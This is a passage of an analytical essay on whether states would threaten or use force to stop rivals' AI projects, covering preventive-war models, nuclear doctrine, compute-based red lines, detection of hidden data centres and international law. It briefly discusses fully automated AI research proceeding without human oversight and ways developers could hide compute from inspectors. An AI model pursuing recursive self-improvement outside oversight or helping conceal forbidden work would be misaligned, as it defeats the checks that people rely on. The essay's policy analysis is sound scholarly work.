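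In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and experts convened by the Vatican issued the Rome Declaration, an unofficial text that goes a little further. It calls for a treaty against "reckless" use of AI in nuclear operations. It also calls for preventing malicious use of AI in cyberattacks on nuclear infrastructure, which would restrict one use of a powerful model but would not stop anyone from building one.

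The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They could use that dialogue to tell each other whether any AI project would be grounds for nuclear use. They might also discuss attacks on AI projects, which existing doctrines come closer to covering than the projects themselves. A training run in Indiana meets none of the American or Russian conditions for nuclear use, but an airstrike on the data center running it would be an attack on American infrastructure, one of the Pentagon's 2018 examples of attacks that could lead to nuclear use. A single strike might not be "significant" enough to count, though a campaign against several data centers and the power grid that supplies them might well be.

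## Would a nuclear-armed state that is losing the AI race threaten war?

No nuclear-armed state is known to have a doctrine that threatens an attack over AI development, but a government might ignore its doctrine if it believed it was about to fall behind permanently. It would then have a motive for preventive war, because it could fight now instead of facing a much stronger rival later. Political scientists have studied this motive for decades, and several writers have recently applied their ideas to AI.

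### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want. If two governments agreed on how a war would probably end, they could divide what they were fighting over accordingly and avoid the war. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, according to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a settlement may depend on a promise nobody can enforce. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but it will have little reason to honor them once it can demand better ones. The rival knows this, and may prefer to fight while it still has a decent chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that it can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about the other, if power shifts far enough and fast enough.

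Suppose two countries share benefits worth 1 unit a year, forever. Both value each year's benefits at 0.9 of the previous year's (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 15% of the stake, or 1.5. The laggard has a 50% chance of winning a war this year. Next year its rival's AI will be ready, and the chance will drop to 10%.

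Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1.5 = 3.5 to the laggard. Attacking next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than getting nothing, so from then on the rival can keep everything without fear of war. The most the rival can credibly offer for peace is all of this year's benefits, and the laggard attacks because those are worth only 1.

The rival would willingly give up more than 1 to avoid this. It expects only 3.5 from the war, so it could give the laggard 4 and keep 6, which would leave both better off. But most of the 4 would have to come out of future years, when the laggard could no longer force the rival to hand it over.

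If war does each side damage worth 60% of the stake, attacking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so the laggard keeps the peace even though it expects to end up with almost nothing. It would attack only if the damage were less than 40% of the stake. A nuclear war would surely do more damage than that, but a government might hope that a raid on a few data centers would do less.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel the same desperation that led Japan to attack the United States in 1941 if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. He draws the comparison in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers.

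### Threatening before attacking

Before attacking, a laggard can demand that the leader stop its project. Stopping would remove the cause of the problem, so the laggard wouldn't have to rely on a promise about the future. If the leader stops and the two countries go on sharing equally, each gets 5, which both prefer to the 3.5 they each expect from war.

The leader might still refuse. If it carries on and nobody attacks, it gets half of this year's benefits and all of those afterwards, or 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Compared with stopping, it therefore gains 4.5 if there is no attack and loses 1.5 if there is a war. By the earlier formula, *B* / (*B* + *C*), it will stop only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 4.5/6, or 75%.

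A war that did damage equal to 60% of the stake would frighten the leader more, and the threshold would fall to about 43%. But the laggard would no longer have any reason to carry out the threat. Its basic difficulty is that the limited war it may be willing to start doesn't scare the leader enough, and it would also want to avoid a war that does.

### What makes a preventive attack more likely

The most direct study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables they use:

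- what kind of shift in power the attacker expects, including its size and speed
- how well the available forms of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether the attacker thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable

Inevitability matters because a state that expects a war anyway can't avoid its costs by waiting. In the example, the laggard would not choose a war that cost it 60% of the stake. But if such a war were certain to come next year, waiting would be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 6) = −3.5, which is worse than the −1 from fighting now.

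Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find the risk highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and to last. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. One likely reason for the difference is that a state with AGI knows what it has and may have new weapons to defend it with, while a state that is behind would have to risk war based on a forecast.

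Clark points out that people who explain to governments how powerful AI could become may be making an attack more likely. Mueller advises the leading country to avoid overselling AGI's military potential when a rival is nervous. He admits that a government has little control over this, because companies have strong reasons to make big claims to investors.

Mueller also notes that an "attack" could target a chip factory, a power line, a model or a researcher, using anything from a missile to a bribe. He thinks a government choosing among these options will mainly consider how outrageous an action is and how easily the victim could tell who did it. A state that is behind and can act secretly may not need to threaten anyone, and threats of retaliation may not deter it.

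Even an open attack may be hard to deter by threatening to respond in kind. Mueller compares a laggard to a chess player who is happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. A country with a few small data centers would accept losing them if the leader lost its large ones. The leader would have to threaten something else the laggard valued, which would make the conflict more dangerous.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, but that leaders might also avoid great risks when they cannot tell how big or how near the danger is.

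### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main case for an American crash program to build superintelligence is also a reason to expect a preventive attack on it. Supporters of such a program say that the first country to succeed will have a decisive military advantage. The paper replies that this could be true against a nuclear-armed country only if superintelligence undermined that country's ability to retaliate. In that case, China and Russia would see the American project as a threat to their existence. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against it, hoping that the United States would not answer with an all-out nuclear war.

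Katzke and Futerman consider three ways this danger might be avoided and find none reassuring. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that is hard when the projects use so much electricity and so many chips. Or rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing.

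The United States faces a similar dilemma over theft. It loses its lead if China can steal its AI work, but China has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They test the case for racing on its own assumptions and do not claim that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. If those assumptions are wrong, much of the danger they describe disappears.

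Fearon, whose theory explains why a laggard might attack, thinks they are wrong. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. However capable its AI was, the plan would depend on thousands of machines and people working correctly the first time, in an operation nobody could rehearse. If the target has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and on average two survive.

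The target can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon suggests several methods:

- It can build large numbers of decoys. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that combining sensor data well enough to sort real weapons from fakes may be beyond any computer.
- It can choose movements by something like a coin flip, which an AI without detailed physical information about the coin could not predict.
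- It can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly.
- If the oceans become transparent, it can put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow.

Even a perfect missile defense would not rule out a nuclear attack, because a country could smuggle a bomb across a border or send one into a harbor by underwater drone.

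*Against racing to AGI* is less reassuring. It raises the same worry about hidden submarines and adds that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems very quickly. These claims partly answer a different question from Fearon's. He asks whether an attacker could be confident of escaping retaliation, and he accepts that AI might weaken a nuclear force as it is deployed today. He expects the force's owner to fix the weakness, but building decoys and moving submarines takes time. A state losing the race would be most frightened after its rival's breakthrough and before its own countermeasures were ready.

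A state might attack out of fear alone. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent. Mueller notes that it could believe this even if neutralizing the deterrent were technically impossible.

But if the laggard's leaders agree with Fearon, they have much less reason to fight now, because they will still be able to make nuclear threats later. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more of the risk of war that Schelling described, so a country with poor AI can still take part. In the example, the laggard expected nothing after this year. If its arsenal let it keep 30% of the later benefits, peace would be worth up to 1 +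 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and it would no longer attack.

### How fast and how certain is the shift?

Other skeptics doubt that AI will shift power suddenly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. He thinks many advantages will take years to become useful, because new discoveries have to be validated and new weapons have to be manufactured. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country gains the power to dominate the rest, or when the others have a clear last chance to stop it.

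The example shows why speed matters. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning still falls from 50% to 10%, but over ten years, at four points a year. War now is worth 3.5, as before. War next year would be worth 0.46 × 10 − 1.5 = 3.1, so the rival would still have to offer the laggard something then. Peace is now worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.1, or about 3.8, which is more than war. The rival can keep the peace by giving the laggard about 71% of this year's benefits and a smaller share each year after that. This works as long as the laggard's chance of winning falls by no more than about seven points a year. The laggard ends up as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but at no point would it do better by fighting than by accepting the rival's offer.

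Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, without anyone knowing how large a lead is or how long it will last. If the laggard in the sudden-shift example isn't sure that the shift will come, and expects to keep half the benefits if it doesn't, it attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 44% likely. Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders would think the shift unlikely, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would reduce the danger of war, but it might also lead them to neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

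The available evidence about China supports the skeptics for now. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if one side suddenly faced strategic defeat. The most likely cause is probably fully automated AI research, which could produce ten years of change in one or two. The skeptics therefore have a strong case about how governments see AI today, but a weaker one about how they will see it in the future.

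A leader that wanted to reassure a laggard could also try to solve the commitment problem directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to abuse any power AI gave it over its adversaries. It finds this very hard if adversaries are confident that the United States will gain that power and abuse it. If they are only worried that it will, which the paper considers more realistic, the promise might be enough to prevent an attack. The example supports this distinction, since a laggard that was about 56% confident of keeping half of the later benefits would already prefer peace.

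Such a promise has to bind a government that is too strong for anyone else to punish. Delaney mentions the unusual solution of building the promise into the AI. The United States would design its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone from building a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself so tightly. The laggard would also need a way to check that the models had the rule.

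### One analyst's estimate

Delaney is one of the few writers to put numbers on all this. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the laggard, and breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this a 70% chance.
2. If so, China will attack or sabotage American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. He gives this 60%.
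3. If both are true, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. He gives this 60% too.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. The estimates are one person's judgments and aren't based on data. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten points would give 39%.

Delaney says he treats the claims as largely independent, but multiplying his estimates doesn't require independence, because each estimate assumes that the earlier claims are true. Still, changing one estimate without reconsidering the others could give a misleading result. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. If the United States became more determined, it would probably be less likely to back down, and China would probably be less likely to act.

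The larger problem is what the 25% measures. Delaney's estimates imply four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

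Delaney presents 25% as the chance that these events will slow AI development by at least six months, but his estimates imply 42%, because by his own definition the delay has already happened in both of the last two rows. A major war seems most likely in the 17% row. The table also has no row for the clearest case of successful deterrence, in which an American government expects an attack and decides not to race at all, though he mentions this possibility.

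Delaney's 42% covers a range of possible actions, from cyberattacks and cutting cables to nuclear explosions high above the United States meant to destroy its electronics, so it is not the chance that China would threaten war. He thinks the likelihood falls greatly as the actions become more severe, but he gives no separate figure for open military force.

Hendrycks and Khoja, in AI Frontiers, reply to critics who doubt that governments have the foresight to act. They assume that Chinese analysts understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do, and they point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it. Their reply is convincing about espionage and preparation, but a missile strike on another nuclear power needs an order from national leaders, who may not share their analysts' expectations.

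### Nuclear weapons as a substitute

States that can't match a rival's army have often relied on nuclear weapons to compensate, as the United States did in Europe in the 1950s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had a huge nuclear arsenal and an army it could barely pay. In 1993 it abandoned the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and its doctrine of 2000 allowed a nuclear response to a large conventional attack. Pakistan, which has a much smaller population and economy than India, has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2011 it tested Nasr, a short-range missile meant to deter an invasion by Indian tanks.

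Russia and Pakistan mainly used nuclear threats to discourage an attack, while their rivals went on buying better weapons. Both countries accepted being weaker and tried to make the weakness matter less. A laggard that hoped to make up for weak AI in the same way would warn its rival not to use AI to disarm or invade it, and would not need to stop its rival's training runs.

Pakistan has hinted at broader conditions. In 2002 two Italian physicists reported that General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning staff, had told them Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took much of its territory or destroyed much of its armed forces. He said it might also use them if India strangled its economy or destabilized it politically. A state that is losing the AI race and fears AI-driven economic pressure or propaganda could easily adopt similar language. Even so, Kidwai was describing harm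 that India would already be doing.

Missile defense is a closer precedent for threatening a rival over something it is building. In 2012 Russia's top general, Nikolai Makarov, said that Russia might preemptively attack American missile defense sites in Europe if the situation got worse. The United States opened a site in Romania in 2016 and later another in Poland, and Russia attacked neither. Russian leaders may have decided that new missiles were a safer response, or may never have intended to carry out the threat.

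### Russia and China

Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it has no other way to compete. Russia's data centers are small, so it would lose little if the two countries attacked each other's. It also has a very large nuclear arsenal and often mentions it.

But Russia would gain less from stopping the United States than its weakness suggests. If American projects stopped, China would probably take the lead, and Russia would depend even more on a neighbor with ten times its population. To avoid being dominated by anyone's AI, Russia would have to threaten both countries. It might instead hope to get advanced AI from China. Russia has also lived for decades with a richer and better-armed NATO. If Fearon is right that Russia's nuclear forces will survive, American AGI would worsen that situation but not fundamentally change it.

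China has more to lose from a war over AI, and it has a better alternative. In 2026 it was only months behind the United States in AI development. Mueller thinks China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy or steal the results and put them to better use. An attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

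This strategy could fail because China has fewer advanced chips, so even if it stole the best American model, it might not be able to run it on the same scale. Delaney also notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might discover late that it can't keep up, and that kind of sudden shift makes preventive war attractive.

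An early threat therefore seems more likely to come from Russia, which has fewer alternatives but has made many nuclear threats without carrying them out. China would probably wait longer. A Chinese threat would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the leadership had given up on catching up. Delaney adds that Chinese strikes on American AI sites would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, since China would no longer be deciding whether to start a war.

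## Can a state define and detect the AI work it would punish?

A state that threatens force over AI has to tell its rival what it forbids and find out whether the rival is doing it anyway. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed, and three of them concern the red line, the act that the state says will bring a response. The rival must be unable to get what the threatening state fears without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to explain the line clearly and detect a crossing.

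A nuclear attack meets these conditions easily. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a launch is unmistakable and that the victim can see the missiles coming. With AI, a government could draw the line at the size of a training run, total computing capacity, what a model can do, automated AI research, or military use.

### The size of a training run

A limit on arithmetic operations is the easiest line to state because it is a single number, but people disagree widely about what that number should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements, whose bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

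The number of operations used in training is also a weaker guide to danger than many people assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing involved. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large developers.

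A government that had drawn its red line at 10²⁶ operations in January 2026 would therefore have permitted most of that year's Claude models. It might also have wrongly accused Anthropic of crossing the line. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, replied by halving an estimate for one series of Claude models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing to 25,000. But Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest public model may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that matching it with the newest methods might still take about that many. If so, the line would cover the most capable models for now, but better algorithms would increasingly let developers build equally capable models without crossing it.

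Outsiders can't count operations from a satellite. At the rate assumed earlier, the largest site would reach 10²⁶ operations in under four days, and it would look the same from above as on any other day. A rival would probably learn of the run from a spy, or when the company released the model. A developer could also stop just below the limit and improve the model later. MIRI's draft agreement sets a separate, lower limit on further training of a finished model to prevent this, but a foreign government would find that limit even harder to check.

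### Total computing capacity

MIRI prefers to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Outsiders can see much more of this activity, months or years in advance, because large sites need a lot of construction and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. In one test, image-analysis software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

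A site with 10,000 H100s could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. These results also assume that nobody is hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that roughly a million AI chips may have no known owner. Electricity use might not reveal a hidden site either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

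A developer could instead spread the work over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers clusters of 16 chips, with each cluster using as much electricity as about 20 American households. A developer would need roughly 130 clusters to complete 10²⁶ operations in two years. About 235,000 American businesses use enough power to hide one, but inspectors who visited fewer than 3,000 of them a year at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. This is encouraging for a government policing its own companies, but it doesn't help much against a rival government, which controls the meters and can refuse to let inspectors in.

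It is also hard to tell from a country's computing capacity what the capacity is for, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. The United States and China already have far more chips than a dangerous project would need, so a limit low enough to prevent one would require both countries to dismantle much of an existing industry. A limit on further growth would be easier to obey but would leave existing capacity in place.

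### Measured capabilities

A government could forbid the AI abilities it fears. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill at cyberattacks. Such a ban would stay relevant however little computing power a model needed.

Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and a foreign government can test only what the developer releases. MIRI notes that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. Abilities also improve together, so a company trying to build a better programming assistant will probably make it better at AI research too, and might cross the line without meaning to.

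Testing is becoming less reliable. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep getting better at a task as they use more computing power, well beyond the most they used per task in training. A test that uses a modest amount of computing power can therefore miss abilities that a government with a huge data center could get from the same model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

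OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. A developer could obey a limit on loss and still make its models more capable in later training.

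### Automated AI research

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, their term for fully automated AI research. This is close to what states have most reason to fear, and some developers are wary of it too. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a recursion might go too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. Even if they are right, it may be hard to say when the recursion began. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have already begun to automate more of the work of building themselves, and proposes measuring how much of AI research and development AI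 performs. If that share rises gradually, a rival will have trouble naming the month when it became intolerable, which is ideal for salami tactics. A developer could also keep a few people to approve whatever the AIs propose, and say truthfully that its research was not fully automated.

Even invited experts struggle to judge how far automation has gone. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign spy could get the unredacted evidence, but would still have to interpret it, and would probably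 have less of it than METR did.

### Military deployment

A government could wait to use force until its rival puts AI into weapons or uses it in an attack. Other countries would understand this threshold best, since it concerns military acts. But it is also the latest possible threshold, and by then the rival has the model and perhaps the advantage that the threat was supposed to prevent.

Deployment isn't always visible either. Satellites can count new missile launchers, but a software update can make existing drones much more effective without changing how they look. An observer could also mistake a routine update for a breakthrough. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's coding style in a cyberattack, so the victim might not know whom to punish.

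### Two ways to be wrong

Thresholds based on what outsiders can see early, such as chips and buildings, are the least closely tied to danger, while more relevant thresholds are hidden or come late. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a government relying on such evidence could make two kinds of error.

A state could mistakenly attack a harmless project. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. A state could also miss a dangerous project, for example because its spies fail to notice a powerful new model design. Arnold gives the real example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong and unexpectedly cheap model in January 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and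 Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The United States has made both errors with nuclear programs. It invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear program at the time, and it misjudged the Chinese plant that made the uranium for China's first bomb.

Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if forbidden projects were rare. Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects and one is forbidden. Its opponent's spies have a 90% chance of recognizing the forbidden project and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and about five false ones, so each alarm has about a 15% chance of being right.

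A frightened government may attack anyway. Suppose it expects to lose 10,000 if it tolerates a dangerous project, and 3,000 if it attacks any project. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 30%, though at that level seven in ten attacks would be mistaken. If it feared a loss of 30,000, it would attack at 10%. Better intelligence can reduce both missed projects and mistaken attacks, but a more fearful government mostly just misses fewer dangerous projects by making more mistaken attacks.

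Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a threat of sabotage can make visibility worse. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to hide its progress and spread false information about it. Spying to check on a project can also look like an attempt to steal it.

### Vague lines, warnings and inspections

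Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. A developer that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it.

These comparisons work because people agree about the clearest cases. Everyone knows that blacking out a country is hostile, and courts can settle what "reasonable" means. No court can settle such questions for AI projects, and governments don't yet agree that any kind of training is hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague, and want governments to use continuing talks to clarify what they would respond to.

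If talks fail, they say, early escalations can show the rival that it has crossed a line. A minor act of sabotage might do this if the rival recognized it as sabotage, but it wouldn't reveal which part of the project had prompted it. A company testing a new model, buying chips and automating its research at the same time would have to guess which to stop.

Agreed inspections are the most promising way to detect prohibited AI work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show in simulations that inspectors could usually distinguish training from serving customers with an on-site power meter outside the operator's control, because the power drawn in training rises and falls about once a second. Some other kinds of work have a similar rhythm and would cause false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a building's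 design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose auditing how developers divide their computing between research and other work. They think cheating would defeat the basic version but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

MIRI argues that using MAIM to obtain such access is circular. The threat works only if a state can detect violations, but the state needs the threat to get the inspections that would detect them. The circularity is only partial, because the largest data centers are already visible. A state could demand inspections there and treat a refusal as the violation. But a refusal wouldn't prove guilt, since a government might have other reasons to keep inspectors out. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public to protect its secrets from competitors, and a government would worry even more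 about foreign inspectors who might steal a model or choose targets for a later attack.

### Assurance

Better detection matters for the innocent as well as the guilty. False alarms weaken the assurance that, as Schelling argued, every threat needs. Let *d* be the chance of punishment if the rival goes ahead, and *f* the chance if it obeys. For a reprisal that leaves the project standing, the earlier formula becomes

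(*d* − *f*) × *C* > *B*.

The rival with 400 to gain and 1,000 to lose holds back only if going ahead raises its chance of punishment by more than 40 percentage points. If the threatener would punish 70% of violators and 10% of innocent states, the difference is 60 points and the threat works. If mistakes raise the share of innocent states punished to 35%, the difference falls to 35 points and the rival does better by going ahead, even though the threatener would still punish 70% of violators.

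In theory, a harsher punishment could restore the incentive. With *C* at 2,000, a difference of 35 points is enough. But an obedient state would still face a 35% chance of a terrible attack it had done nothing to provoke, which would give it a strong reason to hide its data centers or strike first.

A state that complies also has trouble proving it. It can show inspectors every data center it has declared, but it can't easily prove that there are no others, especially when so many chips are unaccounted for. It also has to trust the state that threatened it not to make new demands once it has stopped the project.

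The state making the threat would need to limit its own AI work too. If China stopped a project under American threat while American companies continued theirs, obeying would bring about the domination China feared. Inspectors would therefore have to check both countries. MIRI suggests studying whether threats would work better alongside credible promises to share the benefits of AI, which would give a state a reason to obey besides avoiding attack.

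## Would a threat of force against civilian computing be believed, and would it be lawful?

Even with a clear red line and reliable inspections, a state would have to convince its rival that it would go to war over a company running computers on the rival's territory. Bombing the company's buildings would be an act of war, yet the company may have broken no law, and its chips may also be processing hospital records. This mismatch makes the threat harder to believe and very hard to justify under international law.

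### Allies, voters, courts and the state's own data centers

A government planning a strike often needs its allies' bases and airspace. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory on the way to Libya, and in 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. To strike China, the United States would probably want to use its bases in Japan, and a 1960 agreement requires it to consult the Japanese government before launching combat operations from them. If Japan allowed this, it would risk missile attacks on its cities because of a Chinese computation. American allies in the Gulf ran a similar risk in 2026. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, describes Iran's attacks on data centers there partly as a way to hurt countries that side with the United States.

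Surveys suggest that most people would reject a strike based on a forecast, but governments can change public opinion. Most Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, after the administration had argued for it in public for months. A government trying to stop a training run might not have months to make its case.

Courts are unlikely to block a strike on civilian computing. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons, on evidence that many people later doubted. The owner sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it thought judges should not second-guess such a decision. Legal doubts within a government can still delay its use of force. Before the invasion of Iraq, the head of Britain's armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, insisted on a clear assurance that it was lawful, which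 he received only days before the fighting began.

A state that threatens civilian data centers would also weaken legal protection it may need itself. Any American argument for bombing Chinese data centers would apply to American ones too, and Defense.info reports that three counties in Northern Virginia have more than 300, a short drive from the Pentagon. Other governments have a growing stake in that protection. Lawfare reports that by January 2026 more than 50 countries had launched nearly 130 initiatives to build AI free of foreign control, and argues that governments that treat model weights as national security assets will want legal protections they used to resist.

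Allies' attitudes also affect how much reputation (*R*) a state can stake on its threat. Eisenhower could stake a great deal on Taiwan because other allies relied on similar American promises. No ally relies on a promise to bomb a data center, and most would be relieved to learn that the threat was a bluff, so *R* might be close to zero.

These obstacles probably matter less than a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate, which adds far more to the cost of attacking (*K*) than an ally's anger does. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of condemnation keeps states from attacking nuclear programs.

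### When may a state use force?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, so announcing a red line can be unlawful even if no attack follows. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute and written by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, lists three exceptions: the target state consents, the Security Council authorizes force, or a state defends itself under Article 51 against an actual or imminent armed attack. The United States and China can each veto a Council authorization, so a state that wanted to bomb either one's data centers would have to claim self-defense.

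Article 51 mentions only an armed attack that "occurs", and some lawyers think a state has to wait for one. Lawyers who would allow earlier action usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels in 1837 when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers now call these requirements necessity, imminence and proportionality. ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law* explains that preventive strikes against distant threats generally fail this test.

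A training run would almost certainly fail the imminence test. It lasts for months, so a worried state has time to deliberate, negotiate or impose sanctions. Any harm would come after the run, if at all. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. AI has become much more capable since their 2024 analysis, but developing a more dangerous model is still not an attack.

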